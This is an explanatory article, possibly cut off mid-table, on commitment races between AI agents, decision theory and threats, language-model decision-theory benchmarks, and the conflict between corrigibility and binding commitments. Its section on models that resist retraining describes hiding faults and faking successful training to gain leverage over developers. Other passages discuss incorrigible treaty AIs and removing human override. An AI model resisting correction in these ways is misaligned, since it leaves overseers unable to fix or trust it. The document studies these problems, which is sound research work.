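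The agents in these experiments were small neural networks that had exact information about each other's payoffs, and the researchers wrote the switching rule by hand. The results show how the failure happens but not how often it would occur in current language models. DiGiovanni plans to test whether such models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones.

### Making a demand revocable

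In the 60 per cent example, System A could add an escape clause, demanding 60 per cent unless it verifies that B has already made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this would solve the problem, because B could exploit the clause by demanding even more. The table compares three rules that A might adopt. The last column assumes that B reads A's rule and then does whatever is best for itself.

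| A's rule | B has already bound itself to demand 60% | B reads A's rule before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand 60% and never revise** | Conflict | A gets 60% |
| **Demand 60%, but accept whatever is left** | A gets 40% | A gets almost nothing |
| **Demand 60%, but fall back to 50% at the lowest** | Conflict | A gets 50% |

Accepting whatever is left is the best of the three rules if B has already committed and the worst if B is still choosing. Falling back to an equal share limits the exploitation but still allows the collision that the clause was meant to prevent. The best rule depends on how likely B is to have committed without looking, which A can't know in advance.

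A could try to hide the clause, so that B sees a firm demand while A keeps a way out. But B may suspect this and refuse to yield, as Schelling expected a target to do when it sees a loophole. If the two can read each other's code, A can't hide the clause.

Hammond and colleagues recommend research on algorithms that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change. This is difficult because, as the table shows, one side's willingness to renegotiate must not reward the other for demanding more. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid this difficulty by leaving both demands unchanged and making a failure to agree less destructive.

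### A delay before commitments bind

*Boomerang*, a proposal published on the forum LessWrong, would give both sides a chance to withdraw without inviting exploitation. Agents would make commitments on a shared platform, such as a blockchain, that records when each commitment arrives. The name comes from a version of Chicken in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and it flies back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it. The basic protocol has three rules.

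1. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed, for example one minute.
2. Before the period ends, the agent sends the platform a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and opens it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent can't make it credible ahead of time.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own commitment becomes final later.

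Suppose Row commits to hold, and a second later Column does the same because it hasn't yet learned of Row's commitment. They would crash without the protocol, which lets both discover the conflict within the minute. Column, whose commitment becomes final later, can then send the decision "withdraw if Row keeps its commitment". Row has no reason to withdraw, so it keeps its commitment and gets 4, while Column yields and gets 1. The waiting period has to be longer than the time needed to verify a commitment, or both commitments could become final before the systems detect the conflict.

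A fourth rule allows for bargaining by letting an agent that committed later make the earlier agent's decision depend on its own. Column could then offer Row 1.5 if both yield. Row would get 4.5 and Column 1.5, so both would gain. This assumes that the two can pay each other, which ordinary Chicken doesn't allow.

In the comments on the proposal, one reader objected that a first mover would prefer a commitment that nobody can revoke, and would make it elsewhere. The reply was that the first mover loses nothing by using the platform. Its commitment becomes final first, so the second mover can't use the delay to put pressure on it. The delay helps only an agent that committed in ignorance and now regrets it. This answer works well for two nearly simultaneous commitments, but an agent that expects to come second still has a reason to commit elsewhere. The proposal describes this as its hardest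 problem. To solve it, the platform would have to be so much cheaper or more credible than the alternatives that hardly anyone used them.

Agents using the protocol could also defeat it. Column might keep its commitment despite being second, hoping to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Or it could announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable intermediary to submit it, which would make the decision credible before the period ends. The agents would also still race to publish first. The protocol makes losing the race less dangerous, but the faster agent still gets the better outcome, whether or not that outcome is fair.

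A more basic difficulty is that the platform orders commitments by time, whereas Kokotajlo's argument depends on what each agent knew when it committed. If training has already given Column a fixed disposition to hold firm, and Row can verify this, Column was bound before it sent any message, and the order of messages makes no difference. Developers would have to deal with such dispositions before deployment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests making developers more aware of the problem and helping them reach agreements, perhaps to build a single joint system. A joint system would remove the second bargainer, but the developers would first have to agree on whose interests it should serve.

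## A standing policy of refusing threats

Kokotajlo's commitment race depends on targets that give in whenever doing so is less bad for them than the threatened harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the risks of advanced AI, argues that a capable agent would instead have a known policy of refusing threats, so anyone who understood it would gain nothing by threatening it. Such an agent could let others commit first without being worse off.

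### Choosing a policy before the threat arrives

Suppose a blackmailer has learned a target's secret and can demand 100 to keep it quiet. Publication would cost the target 400 and gain the blackmailer nothing, but he will publish if the target refuses to pay. Making the demand costs him 5, so he first studies the target and makes the demand only if he predicts the target will pay. His predictions are right 95 per cent of the time.

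Once the demand has arrived, paying costs 100 and refusing costs 400, so a target that compares only these two options pays. An updateless agent instead asks which policy would have looked best before it knew whether a demand would come. A target that always pays receives the demand 95 per cent of the time and loses 95 on average. A target that always refuses receives it only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that it will pay, and loses 20 on average. The updateless agent therefore refuses, even after the demand arrives. With these numbers, refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer predicts correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

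Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. Under this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and compares what would follow from each possible output. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same procedure, so a procedure that outputs "refuse" usually prevents the demand. Two older theories recommend paying. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, and refusing can't undo a demand that has already been made. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act indicates about things it doesn't cause, such as the choice of a similar agent. But a target that already knows about the demand learns nothing favorable from its own refusal.

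Critics object that in the remaining 5 per cent of cases, the updateless agent knows the blackmailer has made a mistake and still loses 400 to save 100. A thought experiment called Bomb is a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two boxes and can see a live bomb in one, while the other carries only a minor nuisance. An almost infallible predictor placed the bomb because it expected the agent to avoid that box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb, since an agent with that policy would almost never find a bomb there. One response is that the theory describes what an agent should bind itself to do in advance, and that carrying it out can still be irrational at the time. Whether it is irrational makes little difference to deterring threats, provided that the agent does carry it out.

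### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Refusing every unfair demand would cause a lot of conflict between agents that disagree slightly about fairness. Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game avoids this. There, a proposer suggests how to divide 10, and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 5 each is fair and the proposer wants to keep 6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer averages slightly less than the 6 × 5/6 = 5 it would have got by making a fair offer.

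The same calculation works for any larger demand. The table leaves out the small reduction that makes unfairness strictly unprofitable.

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|
| **5.00** | Always | 5.00 |
| **5.50** | 91% | 4.09 |
| **6.00** | 83% | 3.33 |
| **8.00** | 63% | 1.25 |

A proposer who sincerely believes that 5.50 is its fair share is therefore refused about one time in eleven. Under this policy, the responder earns 3.33 on average from offers of 4, whereas it would earn 4 by accepting them all. The policy is worthwhile only if proposers know about it and make fairer offers as a result. Many of the students who faced an extortionate program also gave up money by refusing to cooperate fully, though they had no such formula.

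The rule would also reduce the damage in the earlier dispute between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. If A proposes to keep two thirds and B considers one half to be A's fair share, B accepts with probability just under 3/4. If B proposes to keep one half and A considers one third to be fair, A accepts with probability just under 2/3. Conflict then occurs in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, whereas two rigid demands would always lead to conflict.

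### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

The proposer in an ultimatum game is entitled to part of what is being divided, whereas a blackmailer offers nothing that the target didn't already have. If a demand for 100 costs 5 to send, the target must pay less than 5 per cent of the time to make the demand unprofitable. The agent therefore accepts most slightly unfair offers and refuses nearly all blackmail, and it needs a baseline to tell the two apart.

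Suppose a factory has been paying 60 for a part that is worth 80 to it. The supplier now asks for 70 and will otherwise sell to another customer for 65. The demand resembles extortion if the factory compares the new price with last year's, because it loses 10, but it still gains 10 compared with having no supplier. A reasonable test for telling a threat from ordinary bargaining is whether the other side would carry out the harmful act if it had no hope of a concession. The supplier would, because the other customer pays more than the factory's old price of 60, while a blackmailer wouldn't.

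The result of this test depends on when one applies it. Once Schelling's house buyer has made his bet, he really prefers to walk away from a higher price, so a seller who applies the test then would see an ordinary bargainer. If the seller applied it to the moment before the bet, he would see an attempt to force down the price. The same difficulty arises if a company trains a delegate to prefer conflict to any share below 60 per cent. To respond correctly, the other side would have to find out why the company trained it that way.

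Kokotajlo suggests giving an agent a classifier that recognises exploitation and a near-absolute rule against giving in to it. An opponent with a copy of the agent could try millions of demands until it found one that the classifier missed. Kokotajlo thinks the classifier could treat evidence of such a search as exploitation. But a classifier that flags anything suspicious would also make the agent turn down good deals.

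### Threateners that don't respond to refusal

The policy works by changing what threateners do, so it fails against a blackmailer who threatens everyone and always publishes. The table shows the target's average loss against this kind of blackmailer and against one who responds to the policy.

| Target's policy | Blackmailer threatens only predicted payers | Blackmailer threatens everyone |
|---|---|---|
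| **Pay** | 95 | 100 |
| **Refuse** | 20 | 400 |

Refusing is the better policy if fewer than one in five blackmailers are of the second kind.

Yudkowsky considers it foolish to threaten someone who is known to refuse threats. DiGiovanni replies that a threatener can reach its position by the same reasoning as the refuser. The threatener fears that compromise will weaken its bargaining position, so it commits to an aggressive demand before studying any potential target. This would have been a good bet if most targets had turned out to be willing to give in. When the threatener then carries out a pointless threat, it is following through on a gamble that looked worthwhile in advance, and the updateless target justifies its refusal in the same way.

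Kokotajlo agrees that a firm refuser can still suffer harm, even though nobody gains from harming it. He and DiGiovanni both see reasons to expect few threateners of this kind. DiGiovanni thinks an agent would probably accept the risk only if it had extreme values and little to lose. Kokotajlo points out that bullying is worthwhile only if most targets give in, and that AI systems may inherit defences against it from human culture. But they may also inherit human weaknesses, since people and governments sometimes pay ransoms.

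Yudkowsky's wider argument is that two highly capable agents would find some way to avoid an outcome bad for both. He began working on decision theory because he doubted that two such agents would have to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma, where the players need only a way to reach an outcome that both want, from bargaining problems such as Chicken and the ultimatum game. In those games, several outcomes are better than conflict and the players disagree about which to choose, so greater capability doesn't obviously help. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he was describing properties a solution should have and couldn't derive a solution from first principles.

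### Committing to a policy too early

An updateless agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before it learned about the agents around it. If it believed that 10 per cent of blackmailers threaten everyone, it would expect refusing to cost 58 on average and paying to cost 95.50, so it would adopt a policy of refusing. But if the true figure is 40 per cent, refusing costs 172 on average and paying costs 97.

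The agent could have planned for this by adopting the policy "refuse, unless unconditional blackmailers turn out to be common". But this policy gives blackmailers a reason to become unconditional, at least if enough of them act together or each can pass for part of a larger group. To remove this incentive, the agent has to ignore some true and useful information. How much it should ignore depends on its initial beliefs about others, and two agents with different initial beliefs may choose incompatible policies. Going updateless in this way is therefore an early commitment of the kind that causes commitment races, even though the agent makes it to protect itself.

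An agent also can't plan for possibilities it hasn't thought of. In one example, Alice is about to play the ultimatum game and has never heard of Yudkowsky's rule. Because she worries about conflict, she binds herself to accept any offer above 20 per cent. A proposer who knows this can keep almost 80 per cent. Alice would have preferred Yudkowsky's rule if she had known about it.

**Open-minded updatelessness** is meant to correct mistakes like Alice's. An open-minded agent revises its policy when it discovers a possibility it had never considered, or when it changes its mind about how to set its initial beliefs. It switches to the policy its earlier self would have chosen with this better understanding. It doesn't abandon a policy merely because it learns which of several foreseen situations it is in. After learning about the probabilistic rule, Alice could adopt it, but she still couldn't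 give in just because a demand had arrived.

A broader version would allow any revision that the agent would endorse if it were wiser. The agent then has to define "wiser", and it could get this wrong too. If it defines wisdom as reasoning well within its present framework of probabilities, it can't act on a later discovery that this framework was mistaken. An opponent might also present an argument for giving in as a philosophical discovery. And open-mindedness doesn't resolve a conflict that both sides had foreseen. If two agents each knew that the other might already have demanded 60 per cent, learning that it did gives neither a reason to revise.

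### A proposed solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that agents have no need to rush into commitments. On this view, an agent mainly needs to commit before it examines the other side's commitment. It can put off simulating the other side, think for as long as it likes, and bind itself to a fair demand first. Threats against it are useless because by the time it sees one, it has already committed not to give in.

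The post adds a rule to limit the damage if the two demands overlap. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so only 6 per cent of the pie is wasted. The second penalty discourages gambling on a high demand. Without it, a side that demanded 70 per cent would still get 49 against an opponent that demanded 51, and would get the full 70 if the opponent demanded only 30. When both sides apply the penalty, demands of 70 and 51 leave them with 28 and 9 per cent respectively.

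Both sides lose much more under this rule when their demands overlap by a larger amount. If both demand 60 per cent, as in DiGiovanni's example, each keeps only 20 per cent. The proposal therefore relies on superintelligent agents guessing each other's standard of fairness fairly accurately.

Within days of publishing the post, its author became less confident and then reported a possibly fatal flaw. The flaw involves a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple or rigid that nobody can negotiate with it. A refuser could make an exception and yield to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. This would avoid a pointless conflict and doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because the exception excludes agents that were influenced by it. But if refusers reason this way, agents that blindly turn themselves into rocks do well, and the race returns.

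A commenter replied that refusal should target whoever decided to create the rock. If unfair bargainers often disguised themselves as rocks, others would come to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might be right but was less sure than before that races end fairly. The argument works only if the decision to become a rock depends in some way on how others respond to rocks, even if the agent deciding can't predict those responses in detail. The author still defends the penalty rule as a way to stop small overlaps from becoming disasters.

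### What language models favour

The largest set of measurements comes from DTBench, a dataset built by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues. The research group Epoch AI describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's choice reveals something about how similar agents behave. 407 of the questions test understanding and have a correct answer. The other 130 measure attitudes. One example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second, visible prize behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, while causal decision theory recommends taking both.

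More capable models tend to favour the evidential answer. Oesterheld and colleagues found this in 2024 using both their own questions and general measures of ability, according to *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) quote a similar finding from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked to name the correct decision theory.

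These answers provide only indirect evidence about threats. DTBench contrasts causal with evidential decision theory, but an evidential reasoner that has already received a blackmail demand still pays. Refusal depends on updatelessness, which the benchmark doesn't measure separately. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer, and ordinary and updateless evidential reasoning clearly gave different answers on only two. Cooper had set aside another 16 because they also measure something else. One of those 16 is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her system will learn to follow causal decision theory, and a model can answer "no" without favouring that theory.

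Models' choices in games are also less uniform than their stated attitudes. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar their opponent was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100. Some models cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. A model that reacts to such details may not stick to a policy of refusing threats when a threatener rewords the demand.

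Training can also shift these attitudes unintentionally. Researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both players cooperated, each earned 1, and if both defected, each earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The training rewarded each answer according to how well it did against the other answers in its group. When 90 per cent of them cooperated, a cooperator averaged 0.8 and a defector 1.8. Training therefore favoured defection until nearly every answer defected, even though they all earned less than when most had cooperated.

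Afterwards Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers switched from the evidential to the causal side and two switched the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce the effect cheaply and don't know how large it would be in commercial models. Companies also have a reason to train copies of a model to work together, which might push attitudes toward the evidential side.

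A model with a mistaken attitude wouldn't necessarily correct it through experience, because causal and evidential reasoners judge the same results by different standards, and more data doesn't settle their disagreement. After two copies defect and earn nothing, a causal reasoner sees no error in its choice, because cooperating against a defector would have earned it −1. An evidential reasoner sees defecting as a mistake, because pairs of cooperators earn 1 each.

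A causal reasoner can see the benefit of binding itself to refuse future blackmail, since blackmailers who later study it would find that commitment. But it would see no benefit in refusing a blackmailer who copied its code the day before it made the commitment, because nothing it does now can change that copy. It would therefore keep paying anyone who held an old copy, which would give blackmailers a reason to collect them.

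## AI systems that enforce agreements and AI systems that accept correction

A policy of refusing blackmail works only if the agent's owner can't abandon the policy under pressure. If the owner can order the agent to pay, a blackmailer will take the demand to the owner. Yet many AI safety researchers want people to keep this kind of power over AI systems. They call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Corrigibility lets people repair a dangerous system but also lets them cancel a system's threats and promises.

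### The case for corrigibility

Developers can't specify exactly what they want, so a trained system will probably have goals that are somewhat wrong, and someone has to be able to correct them. A capable system has a reason to prevent that correction, whatever its goals are. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do once someone has switched it off.

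Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), restates five conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues had proposed.

1. The system shuts down when people press the off button.
2. It doesn't try to stop them from pressing it.
3. It doesn't try to get itself shut down.
4. Any successor or helper it builds also respects shutdown.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

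Nayebi proves that maximising a single reward can't guarantee all five. The proof covers settings where the system can be switched off or can tamper with its own reward, and where the reward fails to penalise some disasters. His alternative gives the system five separate objectives in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Suppose their weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the system acts without waiting, its score on the first objective falls from 1 to −1, which lowers its weighted total by 14. Lying, causing irreversible effects and doing the task better could together add at most 13, so the system waits.

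Such a system would be bad at making commitments. The fourth condition stops it from handing a negotiation to a successor that can't back down, as the two systems in DiGiovanni's example did. Nayebi also suggests penalising changes to the system's own values, which would prevent it from removing its ability to concede or adopting a new goal to draw threats away from its principal.

Researchers disagree about how hard corrigibility is to achieve. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that approximate corrigibility might be enough. Even a system with an imperfect idea of its overseer's preferences can predict that the overseer wants the off button to work and doesn't want to be misled. It can also predict that the overseer would want the system's successors to understand those preferences better, so errors would shrink over time. Yudkowsky doubts that this is safe, because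 a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent.

Commenting on Armstrong's (2018) post *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method that would ensure it. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Robert Wiblin presents Max Harms's proposal to train a model with corrigibility as its only goal, because other goals can give it reasons to resist correction.

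Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that a system can satisfy the conditions for corrigibility in a single decision and still do more harm than good, for instance if the person in charge approves harmful actions.

### The treaty AI

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and decision theory, raised the conflict between accepting correction and making commitments in a comment under Christiano's post. AI systems might cooperate better than people because others can inspect them more easily. But Dai asked how other systems could trust an AI system more than they trust the person in charge of it if people can override any binding commitment it makes.

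Christiano replied that an AI system built to enforce an agreement between two parties, which he called a "treaty AI", could not be corrigible by either of them. He considered this a big reason such a system seems a bit scary. He often imagined a judiciary that could correct it. The judiciary could do this even if it were too slow and expensive to enforce the agreement itself, because it would only have to step in when something went wrong. But Christiano acknowledged that designing the judiciary would raise the same questions.

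He also argued that binding and delegating are separate problems. If people can bind themselves by any means, they can do that first and then hand the work to a corrigible AI system. Suppose a seller would gain 40 by ordering its system to break a promise. If the seller has already signed an enforceable contract with a penalty of 50 for breaking the promise, giving the order would leave the seller 10 worse off. The buyer can therefore trust the promise, even though the seller can still correct or shut down the system.

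The penalty also discourages legitimate corrections. If the system makes a mistake that costs the seller 30, and stopping the system would break the contract, the seller does better to let the mistake continue. A court could waive the penalty for genuine mistakes, but it would have to distinguish them from excuses. Christiano's separation also assumes that the parties have some way to bind themselves. Companies can usually rely on a court, but rival states, the parties most likely to want a treaty AI, often can't.

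*April 15, 2040*, a short story published online, is about what people might gain by giving up some control. The tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, so it offers to forgive past fraud and keep tax rates reasonable if taxpayers promise to stop cheating. The deal takes effect if 90 per cent of the taxpayers in each bracket sign. The narrator asks his AI assistant whether he could sign and then cheat anyway. The assistant replies that signing requires it to commit never to break the agreement, even if he orders it to. He then asks about switching to a different assistant, but that won't work because his current one has to attach his tax return for the year to the agreement. The deal has to bind the owner as well as the assistant, because the owner could otherwise escape the promise by switching assistants.

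Dai commented that the story illustrated the conflict, because even an assistant that starts out corrigible has to give up its corrigibility to sign. Dai had made a similar argument in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* about AI systems that merge into a single agent by combining their goals. A system that its owner can shut down or alter seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible systems will be less competitive, and developers will be tempted to build systems that aren't corrigible.

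The strength of this pressure depends on how well AI systems can cooperate. A neural network may have no explicit goals to combine. Software that can copy itself anywhere may also be able to break an agreement and avoid punishment more easily than a person can.

### How override weakens threats and promises

Suppose a target loses *D* by conceding to a threat and *H* if the threatening system carries it out. Let *o* be the chance that a person overrides the system first. Refusing then costs the target (1 − *o*)*H* on average, so the target concedes only if

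(1 − *o*)*H* > *D*.

If *D* is 30 and *H* is 100, a target facing a 50 per cent chance of override loses 50 on average by refusing and 30 by conceding, so it still gives in. At 70 per cent it loses 30 on average either way, and above that the threat fails.

The same calculation applies to promises and to deterrents, which are threats meant to prevent an attack.

| Commitment | What the other side compares | Fails once the chance of override passes |
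|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Losing 30 by conceding, or 100 if the threat is carried out | 70% |
| **Deterrent** | Gaining 50 from an unanswered attack, or losing 100 to retaliation | 67% |
| **Promise** | Paying 80 in advance for goods worth 100 | 20% |

In these examples, a moderate chance of override prevents the honest sale but not the extortion. The buyer would gain only 20 from the sale, so even a small risk of non-delivery makes paying in advance a bad idea. The threatener demands far less than the damage it threatens, so its threat can work even if its target has much more doubt that it will be carried out. Nuclear deterrence can withstand still more doubt. With the earlier figures for nuclear retaliation, it fails only when the chance of override exceeds about 95 per cent, so keeping a human in charge needn't undermine it.

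The chance that an owner overrides the AI system depends on whether the owner can intervene in time and would want to. If carrying out a threat would also hurt the owner, the owner will want to cancel it as soon as the target refuses. A seller who has already received payment may likewise prefer to keep the goods. In both cases the other side should expect an override whenever the owner can intervene, unless the owner has a reputation or a deposit to protect.

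This gives owners a reason to remove the human. Suppose a threat to extort 30 fails because the chance of override is 80 per cent. Without the human, the threat would succeed, but the system would have a 5 per cent chance of carrying it out by mistake and causing damage of 1,000. The expected damage is 50, which is more than the owner would gain. But if nine tenths of the damage falls on other people, the owner expects to lose only 5 and still profits.

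Hammond and colleagues' concern that people will hand over control to make commitments credible applies to honest sellers as well as extortionists. If the goods in the table cost the seller 60, a sale leaves the buyer and seller each 20 better off, and the possibility of override may be all that prevents it.

### Commitments that leave room for correction

In the comments on *April 15, 2040*, readers discussed ways to make some commitments possible without giving up corrigibility. One suggested escrow, in which a simple mechanism holds money or other resources and releases them when set conditions are met. Nobody can correct the mechanism, but it can't do much harm because it controls only what the parties put into it. In the promise above, the buyer could place 80 in escrow until the goods arrive. The buyer would then lose nothing if the seller's owner overrode the delivery.

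A deposit can also guarantee a promise if it is large enough. If a seller would gain 40 by cheating and the mechanism detects cheating half the time, the deposit has to be at least 80. This becomes impractical when the stakes are very high, since no state could deposit enough to guarantee it won't use a decisive military advantage. A threatener could also put money in escrow that it loses if it doesn't carry out its threat, much as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet.

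The same reply suggested that an AI system could refuse correction for a very short time while it completes a single action, such as a purchase. People could stop it before or after the purchase, but not between payment and delivery. Long contracts can sometimes be divided into such steps. If a buyer exchanges money for goods in ten equal instalments, a human override between instalments leaves neither side owing the other.

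The method is less useful for insurance or a peace treaty, where one side may have to keep its promise years later. It also weakens most threats, because the target can wait until the commitment expires. Waiting protects the target less if it is another AI system with a deadline of a fraction of a second. An AI system can do a lot of damage in one second, for example by transferring all of a company's money, so a safe rule would have to limit the size of the action as well as its duration.

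Short commitments are also easier to check in advance. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system that someone has tampered with will ever violate corrigibility. Such checks are possible for a fixed number of steps, and the owner can prove the result to others without revealing private details of the system. The same should be true of checking whether a system will keep a promise. But a system that can keep only short promises isn't necessarily a good partner. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that systems which care only about the next step are often corrigible but perform worse. They would also have little reason to keep a promise today for a benefit next month.

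Another suggestion was to let the law limit what owners can order. *Treaty-Following AI* develops this idea for states. A government's AI agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. *Law-Following AI 3* gives examples of agreements such agents might help protect, including one in which leading nations stop racing to build advanced AI and share the economic benefits.

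Unlike a general power of override, legal limits can separate harmful commitments from useful ones. A system that obeys the law can refuse both an order to break a valid contract and an order to carry out illegal blackmail. This requires good laws and gives lawmakers a great deal of power. One reader pointed out that an owner might trick the system into believing it was in another country, where different laws apply. For treaties, the more serious problem is that a government could replace the model or retrain it to ignore the treaty. Other governments would then face the verification problems described earlier.

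Another proposal was to allow corrections to the AI system only if every party to the agreement consents. The parties could then stop a mistake that hurts them all, but no party could cancel a promise it regrets on its own. This works less well when a mistake hurts only one party. If an error costs party A 40 a day and party B nothing, B can demand up to 40 a day for agreeing to fix it. People outside the agreement have no say, even if the mistake harms them.

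An independent court could avoid these problems because it could correct a mistake without the consent of a party that profits from it. Suppose the court stops 90 per cent of mistakes but wrongly blocks 5 per cent of proper deliveries. The seller's promise would still be credible, since it stops being credible only when the chance of override passes 20 per cent. The court would also have to refuse to protect extortion, or it would make threats as credible as promises. Whoever controlled the court would control the AI system, so the parties would need a way to correct the court too.

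### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published rules mostly prioritize accepting human correction. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude can disagree with Anthropic and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a "conscientious objector". But it should not use deception or sabotage, try to escape, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even if Claude doesn't accept the arguments for it.

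Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

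Under either set of rules, the people with authority to stop a model can prevent it from keeping a promise. Anthropic's rules still offer some protection against a user, because Claude could refuse to help the user cheat on an agreement. But the user could switch to another model, and Anthropic could retrain Claude. Published rules also help outsiders predict what a model will do. A rival state might trust a model with published rules more than one that simply obeys a single government's orders, provided the state also trusted the developer.

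When two companies use the same developer's model to negotiate, the developer is in effect the third party that can correct it. Some customers regard that ability as a danger. In September 2026 a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A developer might satisfy such a customer by giving up the ability to change its models, but it would then be unable to fix them.

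### Models that resist retraining

A model can also commit to resisting correction by its own developer. Developers generally expect a new model to have faults, and plan to find where it behaves badly and train that behaviour away. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* argues that this plan depends on the model not resisting it. A model that wants to keep its current goals could hide its faults or act as if the training had worked. The post cites an experiment in which Claude resisted attempts to change its values as evidence that the problem is real. Claude was protecting good values against bad ones in that experiment, but the same behaviour would also protect bad values from correction.

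Resisting correction gives a model leverage even if it never makes a threat. Suppose fixing a fault is worth 50 to the developer and normally costs 10. If resistance raises the cost to 40 and makes the fix fail half the time, the expected benefit falls to 25, which is less than the cost. The developer then does better to leave the fault alone, which is in effect a concession to the model. The model gains more leverage as the developer comes to depend on it, because withdrawing it then becomes expensive too.

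A developer could instead offer the model something in return for cooperating. But the model has little reason to trust a developer that can rewrite or delete it. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that the developer sign ordinary contracts with trusted people, who could sue if the developer broke its promise to the model. The proposal argues that this might be more credible than giving AI systems their own right to sue, because AI systems might doubt that human courts would side with them against people. An offer made only to models that resist would reward resistance, so the developer would do better to make the same offer to every model in advance.

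## Programs that read each other before they act

A developer who makes a promise to a model needs a court, or something like one, to make the promise believable. Two programs can sometimes make believable promises without one if each can read the other's code before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004) studied this in *Program Equilibrium*, using what researchers now call a program game. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

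Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, if both players submit this program, they get 3 each. If Row submits anything else, the programs no longer match, so Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, even though both move at the same time and play only once.

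Each program's rule has to depend on the other program's text, not on its action. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. If each shop's price instead depends on the wording of the other's advertisement, both prices are always determined.

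### Cooperation without identical code

Trivial differences between programs can make the identity test fail. If one programmer types an extra space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", both programs defect and each player gets 1. Programmers could agree on a text beforehand, but two companies that build complicated systems at different times would struggle to keep them identical. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

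A more reliable program would respond to what the other one does. It could run the other program and copy its answer, but if both programs do this, they run each other without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result.

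When two such programs meet, each run has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs always cooperate. The table shows how other programs do against this one.

| Other program | How often Oesterheld's program cooperates | Other program's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **The same program, with an extra space** | 100% | 3.00 |
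| **Tosses a coin** | 52.5% | 2.34 |
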